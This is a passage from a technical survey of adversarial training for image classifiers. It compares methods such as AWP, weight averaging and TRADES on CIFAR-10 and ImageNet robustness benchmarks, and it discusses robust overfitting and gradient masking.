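Another way to save computation is to keep the multi-step attack and use it less often. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each minibatch with PGD-10. They draw these images at random, with a probability inversely proportional to the size of the margin in classifier score, so an image with a margin of 0.5 is ten times as likely to be drawn as one with a margin of 5. The loss adds the clean cross-entropy on the whole minibatch to the cross-entropy on the perturbed quarter. On CIFAR-10 they report:

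| Images attacked | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A quarter, by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| A quarter, at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |

Based on the number of passes, this method should save about two thirds of the computation, but measured training time fell by only 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence too. The undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy under the 40-step attack, whereas undefended networks in the other studies fell to 0% under ten steps, so the attack was probably too weak. Attacking fewer images also usually raises clean accuracy, yet attacking a random quarter of them lowered it by seven points, which suggests a problem with that run. Ye and colleagues report no AutoAttack figures, and without them it's unclear whether selection by margin preserves robustness.

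In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) begin with ordinary training and later switch to adversarial training. Unlike a curriculum, their method does not gradually increase attack strength. They report 8–25% less training compute, with similar or better robustness and higher clean accuracy.

The saving depends almost entirely on the number of passes. An ordinary epoch takes one eleventh of the computation of a PGD-10 epoch, so replacing a fifth of the PGD-10 epochs with ordinary ones saves 18%. With a one-step attack, the same change would save only 10%.

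The theory behind the method is less convincing than the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues suppose that ordinary training may leave the network's features less sensitive to changes in the image. But a network trained that way has almost no robust accuracy, so its features are probably more sensitive. A delayed start is still easy to test, because the only new code it needs is a switch.

### When a cheap method is good enough

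N-FGSM is a sensible choice for trying out architectures and settings on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 at budgets up to 8/255. Multi-step training is better for the final network if there is time for it, because training with a one-step attack loses two points, which is as much as many new methods gain. On an unfamiliar dataset, two-step PGD is a safer starting point. It takes 50% more computation than a one-step method, but it didn't collapse in any of the tests by Teymourian and colleagues.

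The most useful signal to monitor during one-step training is the cosine between the image gradient that the attack uses and the image gradient at the perturbed image. Training already does almost all the computation needed for both gradients. Teymourian and colleagues call this cosine PertAlign and found that it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Its normal level depends on the network, from about 0.7 in some residual networks to nearly 1 in vision transformers, so an alarm based on it should respond to a sudden fall towards zero rather than a fixed threshold.

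A second check is to measure PGD-10 accuracy on a fixed set of 500 validation images after every epoch. On CIFAR-10, this adds about 5% to the computation of one-step training. The sampling error is around two points, so a collapse is still easy to see. Because the collapse can happen between two checks, training should also save a checkpoint each epoch. If either check fails, the practitioner can return to the last good checkpoint and continue with two or more attack steps.

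PGD-10 can overestimate robustness, so the trained network still needs to be tested with AutoAttack. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM training gave 18.84% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 1.90% under AutoAttack.

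## Changing the outer minimisation: overfitting, weight perturbation and weight averaging

Training with multi-step attacks avoids the sudden collapse of one-step training, but the network still slowly loses robustness if training runs too long. Most of the remedies below keep the same attack and loss but modify line 4 of the loop. They change when training stops, where the gradient is computed, or which weights the finished network uses.

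### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy throughout training. The learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD rose to 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. In ordinary training, longer runs rarely hurt test accuracy like this.

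The same decline appeared on all four datasets they tried. The figures are robust accuracies under l∞ attacks, at ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest:

| Dataset | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The drop in the learning rate seems to trigger the decline, so Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules. The decline was smoother but still occurred, and the best checkpoints were worse than those from schedules with a sudden drop.

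Early stopping means keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one. (In friendly training, it means cutting the attack short.) With early stopping, a wide residual network trained with plain PGD reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack used in the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. TRADES had also used an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran its code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent algorithms. This was a slight overstatement, because TRADES kept a small lead under AutoAttack, but most of its original lead had come from comparing an early checkpoint with a late one.

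### Why checkpoint selection needs its own images

Choosing the checkpoint that scores highest on the test images biases the reported robust accuracy upwards. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and each is scored on 10,000 test images, giving a standard error of half a point. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 51.1%. The bias also favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more during training.

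Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. The chosen ResNet-18 had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. This 0.2-point bias from choosing on the test set is much smaller than in the example, probably because neighbouring checkpoints fail on many of the same images. It still matters when a paper claims a gain of half a point. Attacking 1,000 validation images after each epoch avoids it and adds about 2% to the computation of PGD training.

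Early stopping also gives up whatever the network would have learned later. Rice and colleagues found that training to the end with weight penalties or augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only early stopping combined with extra pseudo-labelled photographs did clearly better than early stopping alone.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) plotted how the loss changes as a trained network's weights move slightly in a random direction, attacking the images again at each point. Earlier studies had reused images perturbed for the original weights, which underestimates the loss, and had found no clear pattern. With fresh attacks, the loss curves were flat for checkpoints up to the best one, at epoch 103, and became steadily sharper for later checkpoints as the network overfitted.

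Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains for flatness directly. It adds a second inner maximisation, over a change v to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Each image has its own δ, but all images in a minibatch share one v. The constant γ limits the change in each layer l to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights. A relative limit makes sense because, in a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any prediction.

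With the default settings, one update runs as follows:

```
2   ATTACK   find δ as usual, with the weights θ
2b  WEIGHTS  v = gradient of loss(f(x + δ), y) in θ
             for every layer l:  v_l = γ · ‖θ_l‖ · v_l / ‖v_l‖
3   LOSS     L = cross-entropy(f(x + δ), y), with the weights θ + v
4   UPDATE   θ = θ - learning rate · (gradient of L at θ + v)
```

The last line applies the gradient from the shifted weights to the original ones, so v disappears after each update.

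In the two-pixel example, the perturbed image is (0.4, 0.3) and the weights are (2, −1), with a length of 2.236. With γ = 0.01, v has a length of 0.022 and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Adding v moves the weights to about (1.982, −1.013) and raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.478. The gradient there is (−0.152, −0.114). Updating the original weights with this gradient and a learning rate of 1 gives (2.152, −0.886), almost the same as the (2.151, −0.887) from an ordinary update. The method matters more in a deep network, where a small change in the weights can change the gradient a lot.

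The new loss, taken at θ + v, equals the ordinary adversarial loss at θ plus the increase from θ to θ + v. This increase measures sharpness and is smaller where the loss is flatter, so minimising the new loss lowers both the adversarial loss and the sharpness. In the example, the adversarial loss is 0.474 and the increase is 0.004.

AWP adds one forward-backward pass per update. With PGD-10, this raises the number of passes from eleven to twelve, or by 9%, and Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time. With a one-step attack, the extra pass would raise the number from two to three, or by 50%. Taking more steps to find v, or alternating several times between δ and v, brought little or no benefit.

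### What AWP does to robustness and clean accuracy

On a ResNet-18, AWP removed most of the late decline and also raised the peak. Robust accuracies are under 20-step PGD, with γ = 0.01:

| Dataset | Standard, best | Standard, last | AWP, best | AWP, last | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% | +1.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% | −3.57 |
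| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% | −2.14 |

On wide residual networks, with γ = 0.005, the effect on clean accuracy was smaller. The last two rows use the pseudo-labelled photographs of Carmon and colleagues:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% |
| Standard with AWP | 85.57% | 58.14% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% |
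| TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| Extra photographs | 89.69% | 62.60% | 59.53% |
| Extra photographs with AWP | 88.25% | 63.73% | 60.05% |

The gains under AutoAttack are 1.4 points for standard training and 3.1 for TRADES. Croce and Hein measured the 53.08% for TRADES on the original released network, so a different training run may account for some of the 3.1 points, but the gain under PGD is nearly the same, at 2.9 points. With the extra photographs, AWP adds only half a point and lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points, which would be expected if the photographs had already removed most of the overfitting. Wu and colleagues used the test images to pick the best checkpoint for each attack, so all the figures may be slightly high.

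A flat loss surface doesn't guarantee high test robustness by itself. Standard training with early stopping gave the flattest surface of the methods compared, but not the highest test robustness, because it stopped when robust accuracy on the training images was only 60%. Raising γ to 0.02 also gave a very flat surface, but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images. Values between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well for both standard training and TRADES.

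The theoretical argument for AWP is weaker than these results. It uses a bound on the test error that includes the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights. AWP minimises the worst-case rise, which is at least as large. But random changes had almost no effect on the loss until they were about as large as the weights. At γ = 0.005 the average rise was therefore already close to zero, so reducing it can't explain the gain.

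### Robust weight perturbation

AWP computes v from every image in the minibatch. To test which images are needed, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, grouped the perturbed images by loss and computed v from one group at a time. Images with a small loss were enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Images with a large loss didn't prevent it, and using them lowered robustness.

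Their method, robust weight perturbation (RWP), computes v only from images whose loss is at most a threshold, 1.7 on CIFAR-10. A loss of 1.7 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.18, not far above the 0.10 of a random guess. Early in training most losses are higher, so the method does not perturb the weights. Later it takes up to ten steps to find v, and stops once no image is below the threshold. An update with PGD-10 can then need 21 passes instead of 11, so the late epochs may take nearly twice as long as in standard adversarial training.

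On a ResNet-18, RWP ended training within 0.6 points of its peak robust accuracy, whereas standard training lost 7.2 points. The wide networks gave these results:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.52% | 55.47% | 54.51% |
| Standard with AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 55.78% |
| Standard with RWP | 86.86% | 62.87% | 56.62% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.55% | 59.20% | 55.92% |
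| TRADES with RWP | 86.14% | 60.45% | 58.07% |

RWP recovers the clean accuracy that AWP loses. Its robustness gain over AWP is doubtful for standard training, where it leads by 4.3 points under PGD but only 0.8 under the margin attack. Weighting schemes such as GAIRAT also gained much more under PGD than under stronger attacks. RWP's gain is more convincing with TRADES, where it leads by 1.3 points under PGD and 2.2 under the margin attack.

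### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging, which Rebuffi and colleagues needed to make augmentation work, usually means testing the network with an exponential moving average (EMA) of its weights:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the average mainly reflects the last thousand updates, or about two and a half epochs of CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128 images. Averaging requires memory for a second copy of the weights but adds almost no computation.

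Averaging smooths out fluctuations but can't correct a steady drift. If a weight jumps between 1.9 and 2.1, its average stays near 2. If it grows a little in every epoch, the average grows as well and merely lags behind. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MEAT*, compared several ways of combining earlier weights on a wide residual network. SEAT is a method that uses an EMA, and the equal average gives every saved set of weights the same importance:

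| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.23% | 45.62% | 41.99% |
| Equal average | 86.57% | 52.79% | 49.88% |
| SEAT | 86.02% | 54.82% | 47.95% |
| Median | 87.38% | 55.20% | 54.26% |
| AWP | 86.37% | 53.51% | 52.21% |

SEAT had a high peak but lost 6.9 points by the end of training, more than any other method in the table. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the EMA's emphasis on recent weights, which late in training come from overfitted networks. The standard network is a weak baseline, about six points below the PGD recipe of Rice and colleagues in the AdaGAT comparison, so the gains measured against it are probably inflated.

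Hu and colleagues' own method takes the median of each weight across the saved networks. For the values 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0, the average is 2.6 but the median is 2.0. They argue that overfitting produces outliers like the 5.0. The median would not correct a drift that most of the saved networks share, which may be why the method still lost 3.2 points on CIFAR-100.

An EMA protects better against the sudden collapse of one-step training than against robust overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that the averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse. The training loss barely changed between the weights just before the collapse and those just after, so nothing in training pushed the weights back. The paper proposes resetting the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on validation images drops. Combined with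 a new one-step training method, this prevented the collapse in every run and, on CIFAR-100, beat the multi-step baseline under AutoAttack with about half the compute. The average may survive a collapse but not robust overfitting because a collapse takes a fraction of an epoch, while robust overfitting continues for dozens of epochs, long enough for the average to follow.

### Parameter interpolation

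An ordinary EMA never affects the network in training. Parameter interpolation adversarial training (PIAT), which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, continues training from the averaged weights. After epoch n it sets

$$\theta'_n=\lambda\,\theta'_{n-1}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_n,\qquad \lambda=\frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

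and starts the next epoch from θ′. In other words, PIAT keeps a share 1 − λ of the distance that the weights moved during the epoch. It keeps 45% in epoch 10 and only 7% in epoch 120, so late epochs can do little damage. This resembles a lower learning rate, although Rice and colleagues found that gentler schedules alone don't prevent robust overfitting.

Liu and colleagues also changed the loss. Their penalty compares the clean and perturbed logits after dividing each set by its length, so the network can't reduce it by shrinking all its scores, as it could with adversarial logit pairing. With both changes, a ResNet-18 gave these results under AutoAttack:

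| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.28% | 46.33% | 41.36% | 23.85% | 19.55% |
| TRADES | 82.39% | 48.04% | 46.80% | 23.91% | 22.70% |
| PIAT with the new penalty | 80.96% | 48.80% | 47.97% | 26.09% | 25.13% |

The drop in robustness late in training shrinks from about five points to less than one, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 3.3 points at the best checkpoint.

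PIAT without the new penalty gave mixed results on a wide residual network. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of standard training by 4.0 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3. It raised the accuracy of TRADES by 3.4 points under AutoAttack without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of standard training by 5.5 points under AutoAttack and slightly improved clean accuracy.

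### Separate learners for separate goals

*Generalist++*, by Wang and colleagues (2025), merges networks that have trained on different tasks. One learner trains on clean images and another, with the same architecture, on l∞-perturbed images. Each can have its own learning rate and optimiser. After every update, a third set of weights, the global learner, moves slightly towards a mixture of the two:

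$$\theta_g\leftarrow0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(m\,\theta_1+(1-m)\,\theta_2\big)$$

The share m changes during training. From epoch 75 of 120, both learners restart from the global weights every five epochs, which keeps their weights close enough for the average to be a working network. In tests with three learners, restarting every epoch gave the learners too little time to specialise and lowered clean accuracy, while restarting every seven epochs made the merged network slightly worse.

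Further versions add or substitute a learner for l2 perturbations. The figures are for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 under l∞ and 128/255 under l2:

| Learners | Clean | AutoAttack, l∞ | AutoAttack, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, standard training | 87.32% | 46.11% | 53.97% |
| Clean and l∞ | 91.03% | 52.91% | 58.95% |
| l∞ and l2 | 88.10% | 53.29% | 68.07% |
| Clean, l∞ and l2 | 89.66% | 50.62% | 63.44% |

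The first version raises both clean and robust accuracy with about 9% more computation, because the clean learner needs only one pass per update. Adding an l2 learner roughly doubles the computation. The finished network is the same size as an ordinary one.

Weight averaging alone may explain much of the gain in robustness. The global learner is a moving average, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments averaging raised the peak robust accuracy of standard training by at least seven points. A fair control would be half-and-half training with an exponential moving average of the weights. The gain in clean accuracy is harder to explain this way, because averaging raised clean accuracy by only about one point in those experiments. On ImageNet, the first version gained 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy with a ResNet-50.

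Wang and colleagues designed the method to improve the trade-off between goals. These comparisons give one figure per network, so they don't show how much robustness the network loses late in training. Their theory bounds the merged network's error by the errors of the separate learners, but it assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which isn't true of deep networks.

### Why robust accuracy falls late in training

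A shortage of data is the explanation with the most direct support. With half a million extra images, real or generated, the last checkpoint was as robust as the best one. Network size alone can't be the cause, because Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached higher robust accuracy, even though networks of every width lost some of it late in training. If data is the problem, training can also guard against the difference between the training images and the distribution they come from. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) does this by minimising the loss under the worst data distribution near the observed one, which adds about 12.7% to the time per epoch.

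The sharpness of the loss surface helps describe how a network overfits more than it explains why. Sharpness and overfitting increase together, and AWP reduces both. But Yu and colleagues got the same benefit as AWP by perturbing the weights only on images with small loss, and they found that resistance to weight changes didn't by itself improve robustness. They concluded that training must prevent the network from memorising the easy images.

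That conclusion seems to conflict with Lee and Chung's work, in which the damage came from memorising images that the network can't learn robustly. The two may be compatible, because a difficult image also has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Sorting images by their current loss therefore can't separate memorised images from those that were easy from the start.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute overfitting to labels that assign all the probability to one class. Some features, such as wheels, belong to both cars and trucks. They help to separate a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", which the loss penalises when the label is 100% car. Late in training, the network can reduce its loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars.

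To test this, Wei and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its weight in the correct class's score, then averaged the results over perturbed test images of each class to get one vector per class. The cosine between two vectors measures how much the classes share features. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5, which falls to 0.04 if the shared first entry shrinks to 0.2. In a ResNet-18, the sum of the positive cosines rose until the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had fallen sharply by epoch 200. The sum barely changed in a network that was trained with soft labels from a teacher, and that network also overfitted less. These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it, because memorising individual images might also make the classes share fewer features. A stronger test would preserve the shared features without softening the labels.

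The mismatched attack loss that Robey and colleagues blame can't be the whole cause of the decline in robust accuracy, because extra images also stop it. Anyone with a new dataset can test whether a shortage of data contributes by repeating the training with half the images. If robust accuracy then peaks earlier and falls further, collecting or generating more images is likely to help more than another change to the weight update.

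## Comparing and combining the three families

On CIFAR-10, a new loss, attack or weight update typically raises robust accuracy by 0.5 to 3 percentage points over a well-tuned baseline, while training on generated images raises it by about ten. Changing ordinary training settings can also shift robust accuracy by several points, so a fair comparison has to hold them fixed. Two studies from 2026 did this, covering eleven methods in total.

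### How much the settings matter

Reported accuracy for standard adversarial training varies between studies, even when the setups are similar. Hu and colleagues measured 45.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Wu and colleagues measured 52.60%. Both trained wide residual networks of similar size on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The seven-point difference is larger than the gain from any new loss over a well-tuned baseline.

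In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues looked for the causes of such differences and found that papers proposing rival methods had used inconsistent basic settings. A small change in weight decay, which penalises large weights, could change robust accuracy by several points, enough to hide a new method's benefit or to suggest one that wasn't there. They also examined whether batch normalisation uses the current minibatch's statistics or stored averages during the attack, a detail that papers often omit.

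Another study from the same year, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* by Gowal and colleagues, varied the loss, network size, activation function, weight averaging and data separately, then combined the best choices. In the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench, a WRN-34-20 trained this way without extra data has 56.82% robust accuracy, compared with 53.42% for the same architecture trained by Rice and colleagues with plain PGD and early stopping. Using the larger WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy by only 0.32 points, far less than adding extra photographs did on that network.

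### Eleven methods under fixed settings

Wang, Ye and colleagues (*Robust Alignment*, 2026) reran three established methods and a more recent one alongside two versions of their own. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (*Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, 2026) reran six existing methods alongside a new one. Both teams trained every network three times with a weight decay of 0.0005.

Five of the methods are new here:

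- Cons-AT attacks two augmented copies of each image and penalises differences between the network's predictions on them.
- RAAT also attacks two copies. It penalises the network if its prediction on a blend of the attacked copies differs from the same blend of its clean predictions. For images very close to the decision boundary, it cuts the perturbation budget to a tenth.
- RAAT++ adds the loss from MART to RAAT.
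- TRADES-EMFF combines evidence from several sets of features in the network.
- EV-AT has the network output a strength of evidence for each class, and penalises changes in the logarithm of these values under attack. Values of (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.8, but the second set expresses much more certainty about that probability.

The table below also includes figures for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues took most of these from earlier papers, so they are not part of the controlled comparison. The costs for the WRN-28-10 are estimates from the number of passes, while those for the WRN-34-10 are measured times per epoch:

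| Network and origin | Method | Family | Clean | AutoAttack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, rerun | Standard | Baseline | 87.49 ± 0.23 | 50.96 ± 0.26 | 11 passes |
| WRN-28-10, rerun | TRADES | Objective | 85.35 ± 0.57 | 51.88 ± 0.18 | About 1 more |
| WRN-28-10, rerun | MART | Objective | 82.78 ± 0.22 | 50.89 ± 0.29 | About 1 more |
| WRN-28-10, rerun | Cons-AT | Objective | 86.90 ± 0.32 | 50.83 ± 0.37 | About double |
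| WRN-28-10, rerun | RAAT | Objective, min-max | 87.54 ± 0.16 | 51.76 ± 0.24 | At least double |
| WRN-28-10, rerun | RAAT++ | Objective, min-max | 82.80 ± 0.25 | 52.10 ± 0.31 | At least double |
| WRN-34-10, rerun | Standard | Baseline | 85.11 ± 1.60 | 51.63 ± 0.49 | Not timed |
| WRN-34-10, rerun | Standard, Cutout | Input | 84.42 ± 0.14 | 52.07 ± 0.38 | Not timed |
| WRN-34-10, rerun | Standard, AWP | Min-max | 85.28 ± 0.81 | 53.57 ± 0.65 | Not timed |
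| WRN-34-10, rerun | TRADES | Objective | 84.53 ± 0.33 | 52.92 ± 0.35 | 435 s |
| WRN-34-10, rerun | TRADES, AWP | Objective, min-max | 84.89 ± 0.56 | 55.85 ± 0.51 | 545 s |
| WRN-34-10, rerun | TRADES, AWP, Cutout | All three | 85.40 ± 0.22 | 56.39 ± 0.27 | 545 s |
| WRN-34-10, rerun | Improved KL, AWP | Objective, min-max | 85.04 ± 0.21 | 56.18 ± 0.30 | 354 s |
| WRN-34-10, rerun | TRADES-EMFF | Objective | 84.97 ± 0.60 | 50.35 ± 0.19 | 291 s |
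| WRN-34-10, rerun | EV-AT, AWP | Objective, min-max | 88.16 ± 0.28 | 55.38 ± 0.25 | 363 s |
| PreActResNet-18, copied | Weight averaging | Min-max | 83.50 | 49.89 | – |
| PreActResNet-18, copied | AWP | Min-max | 81.11 | 50.09 | – |
| PreActResNet-18, copied | MMA | Objective | 85.50 | 37.20 | – |
| PreActResNet-18, copied | GAIRAT | Objective | 78.70 | 37.70 | – |
| PreActResNet-18, copied | MAIL | Objective | 79.50 | 39.60 | – |
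| PreActResNet-18, copied | SOVR | Objective | 81.90 | 49.40 | – |

Accuracies are percentages. Cutout blanks out part of each training image. Rows for different networks can't be ranked against each other because the studies also used different training schedules.

The measured times don't isolate how long each loss takes to compute. Adding AWP to TRADES increased training time by 25%, but the two newer losses took less time than TRADES even with AWP included, so the programs must differ in other ways.

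### Which differences are larger than the spread

A gain needs to be larger than the variation between training runs. With three runs of each method and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, a difference between the averages is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}}$$

If both standard deviations are 0.3 points, the threshold is 0.7 points. The table applies the formula to accuracy under AutoAttack, treating the spreads in both studies as standard deviations:

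| Comparison | Difference | Threshold | Larger than the spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES and standard, WRN-28-10 | +0.92 | 0.51 | Yes |
| TRADES and standard, WRN-34-10 | +1.29 | 0.97 | Yes |
| MART and standard | −0.07 | 0.63 | No |
| RAAT and standard | +0.80 | 0.57 | Yes |
| RAAT and TRADES | −0.12 | 0.48 | No |
| Standard with and without AWP | +1.94 | 1.32 | Yes |
| TRADES with and without AWP | +2.93 | 1.00 | Yes |
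| Improved KL and TRADES, both with AWP | +0.33 | 0.96 | No |
| EV-AT and TRADES, both with AWP | −0.47 | 0.92 | No |

AWP brings the largest gains. Its effects here are close to the 1.4 and 3.1 points that Wu and colleagues reported for standard training and TRADES, respectively, so an independent team has reproduced its benefit. TRADES also beats standard training by about one point in both studies, much less than its original lead of nine points but close to the 1.7 points in the AdaGAT comparison.

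MART doesn't improve on standard training. On the WRN-28-10, it is 3.1 points more accurate under 100-step PGD, but equally accurate under AutoAttack and 4.7 points less accurate on clean images.

RAAT usefully combines the clean accuracy of standard training with the robust accuracy of TRADES, but it takes at least twice the computation. Wang and colleagues report improvements as relative percentages, so their 0.42% robust gain on this network is a difference of 0.22 percentage points between RAAT++ and TRADES, which is within the spread.

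### Images near the boundary

GAIRAT gives images near the decision boundary more weight, while MMA gives them smaller perturbations. The experiment behind RAAT's smaller budgets bears on this old disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the correctly classified images whose classification an attack could change with a budget of only 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbations on these images, even to zero, hardly affected the network's robustness, and a small perturbation gave better clean accuracy than a full one. Reducing the perturbations on all the other correctly classified images instead lowered robustness sharply.

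They conclude that the network learns little from strong attacks on boundary images. But the two groups may differ greatly in size, and changing the treatment of a small group would have little effect no matter how important each image was. A fairer control would reduce the perturbations on an equally large random sample of the other images.

### What a new loss contributes on its own

Sournac and colleagues also removed parts of EV-AT one at a time. The figures are for a WRN-34-10 with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each image:

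| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| EV-AT with AWP | 86.88% | 56.15% |
| Cross-entropy on clean images instead of the evidence loss | 83.89% | 55.23% |
| EV-AT without AWP | 86.95% | 49.97% |

Without AWP, EV-AT is 6.2 points less robust, below the 52.17% that standard training reached with the same augmentation. The evidence loss adds three points of clean accuracy and about one point of robust accuracy. EV-AT's reported robustness therefore depends on AWP, while its advantage in clean accuracy comes mostly from the loss. EV-AT and the improved KL method also use a smoother schedule and twice the initial learning rate of the other methods, so even the comparison with TRADES and AWP does not isolate the effect of the loss.

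Both studies rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which implicitly assumes that an attacker alters half of all images. EV-AT beats improved KL on that measure because it is 3.12 points more accurate on clean images and only 0.80 points less accurate under attack. If an attacker altered more than about 80% of images, improved KL would be the better choice.

Augmentation affects how much accuracy varies between runs as well as the average. With AugMix, TRADES averaged 47.71% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 7.76 points. Two runs near 52% and one near 39% would give those numbers, and a paper based on one run per method could then have reported either result.

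### The leaders combine all three families

In spring 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its training combined generated images, an input change, with the TRADES loss, an objective change. It belongs to the same line of work as the 2023 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, whose recipe also averages the weights, a min-max change. The 2023 network leads on CIFAR-100, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

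One architecture, the WRN-28-10, appears often enough in the list kept by Croce and colleagues to show roughly what each addition brought. These are CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and all of them used extra data of some kind:

| Network | Main ingredients | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | Photographs, reweighted loss | 87.50% | 56.29% |
| Carmon and colleagues | Photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
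| GAIRAT | Photographs, image weights | 89.36% | 59.64% |
| Wu and colleagues | Photographs, AWP | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Photographs, weight averaging, tuned settings | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million DDPM images | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | EDM images, longer training | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Cui and colleagues | Generated images, improved KL | 92.16% | 67.73% |

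The tuned recipe of 2020 improved on Carmon and colleagues' result by 3.2 points with the same kind of data. Better images and longer training added about four points to the 2021 result. The new loss in the last row added 0.42 points of robust accuracy but slightly lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same loss added 0.41 points of robust accuracy and 1.27 of clean accuracy. These are single networks from different teams, so the table can't isolate the effect of each change exactly, but the ranking of the gains by size agrees with the controlled studies.

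On ImageNet at 4/255, the leader is a large vision transformer with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. It is 0.12 points ahead of another adversarially trained transformer with the same architecture. The usual test uses 5,000 images, with a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the two are effectively tied. The choice of network matters more than the method at this level. A ResNet-50 in the list has 34.96% robust accuracy, while a ConvNeXt-T of similar size has 49.46%, although their training recipes also differed.

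### A record that did not last

Ranking by AutoAttack alone would put a different network first. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes modifying a network after adversarial training by adding operators that remove small deviations of the features from their average. The paper reports that this raised one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. Applied to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the operator gave 75.28% under AutoAttack.

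Setting small deviations to zero can mask the gradient. RobustBench therefore also lists the accuracy under the best known attack, which for these networks is APGD with a smooth approximation of the operator's gradient:

| Network | Before the change | After, AutoAttack | After, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, a modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
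| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three gains become small losses. The network with the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 is no more robust than the network it started from, and ranking by AutoAttack alone would have favored gradient masking.

### The clean accuracy given up

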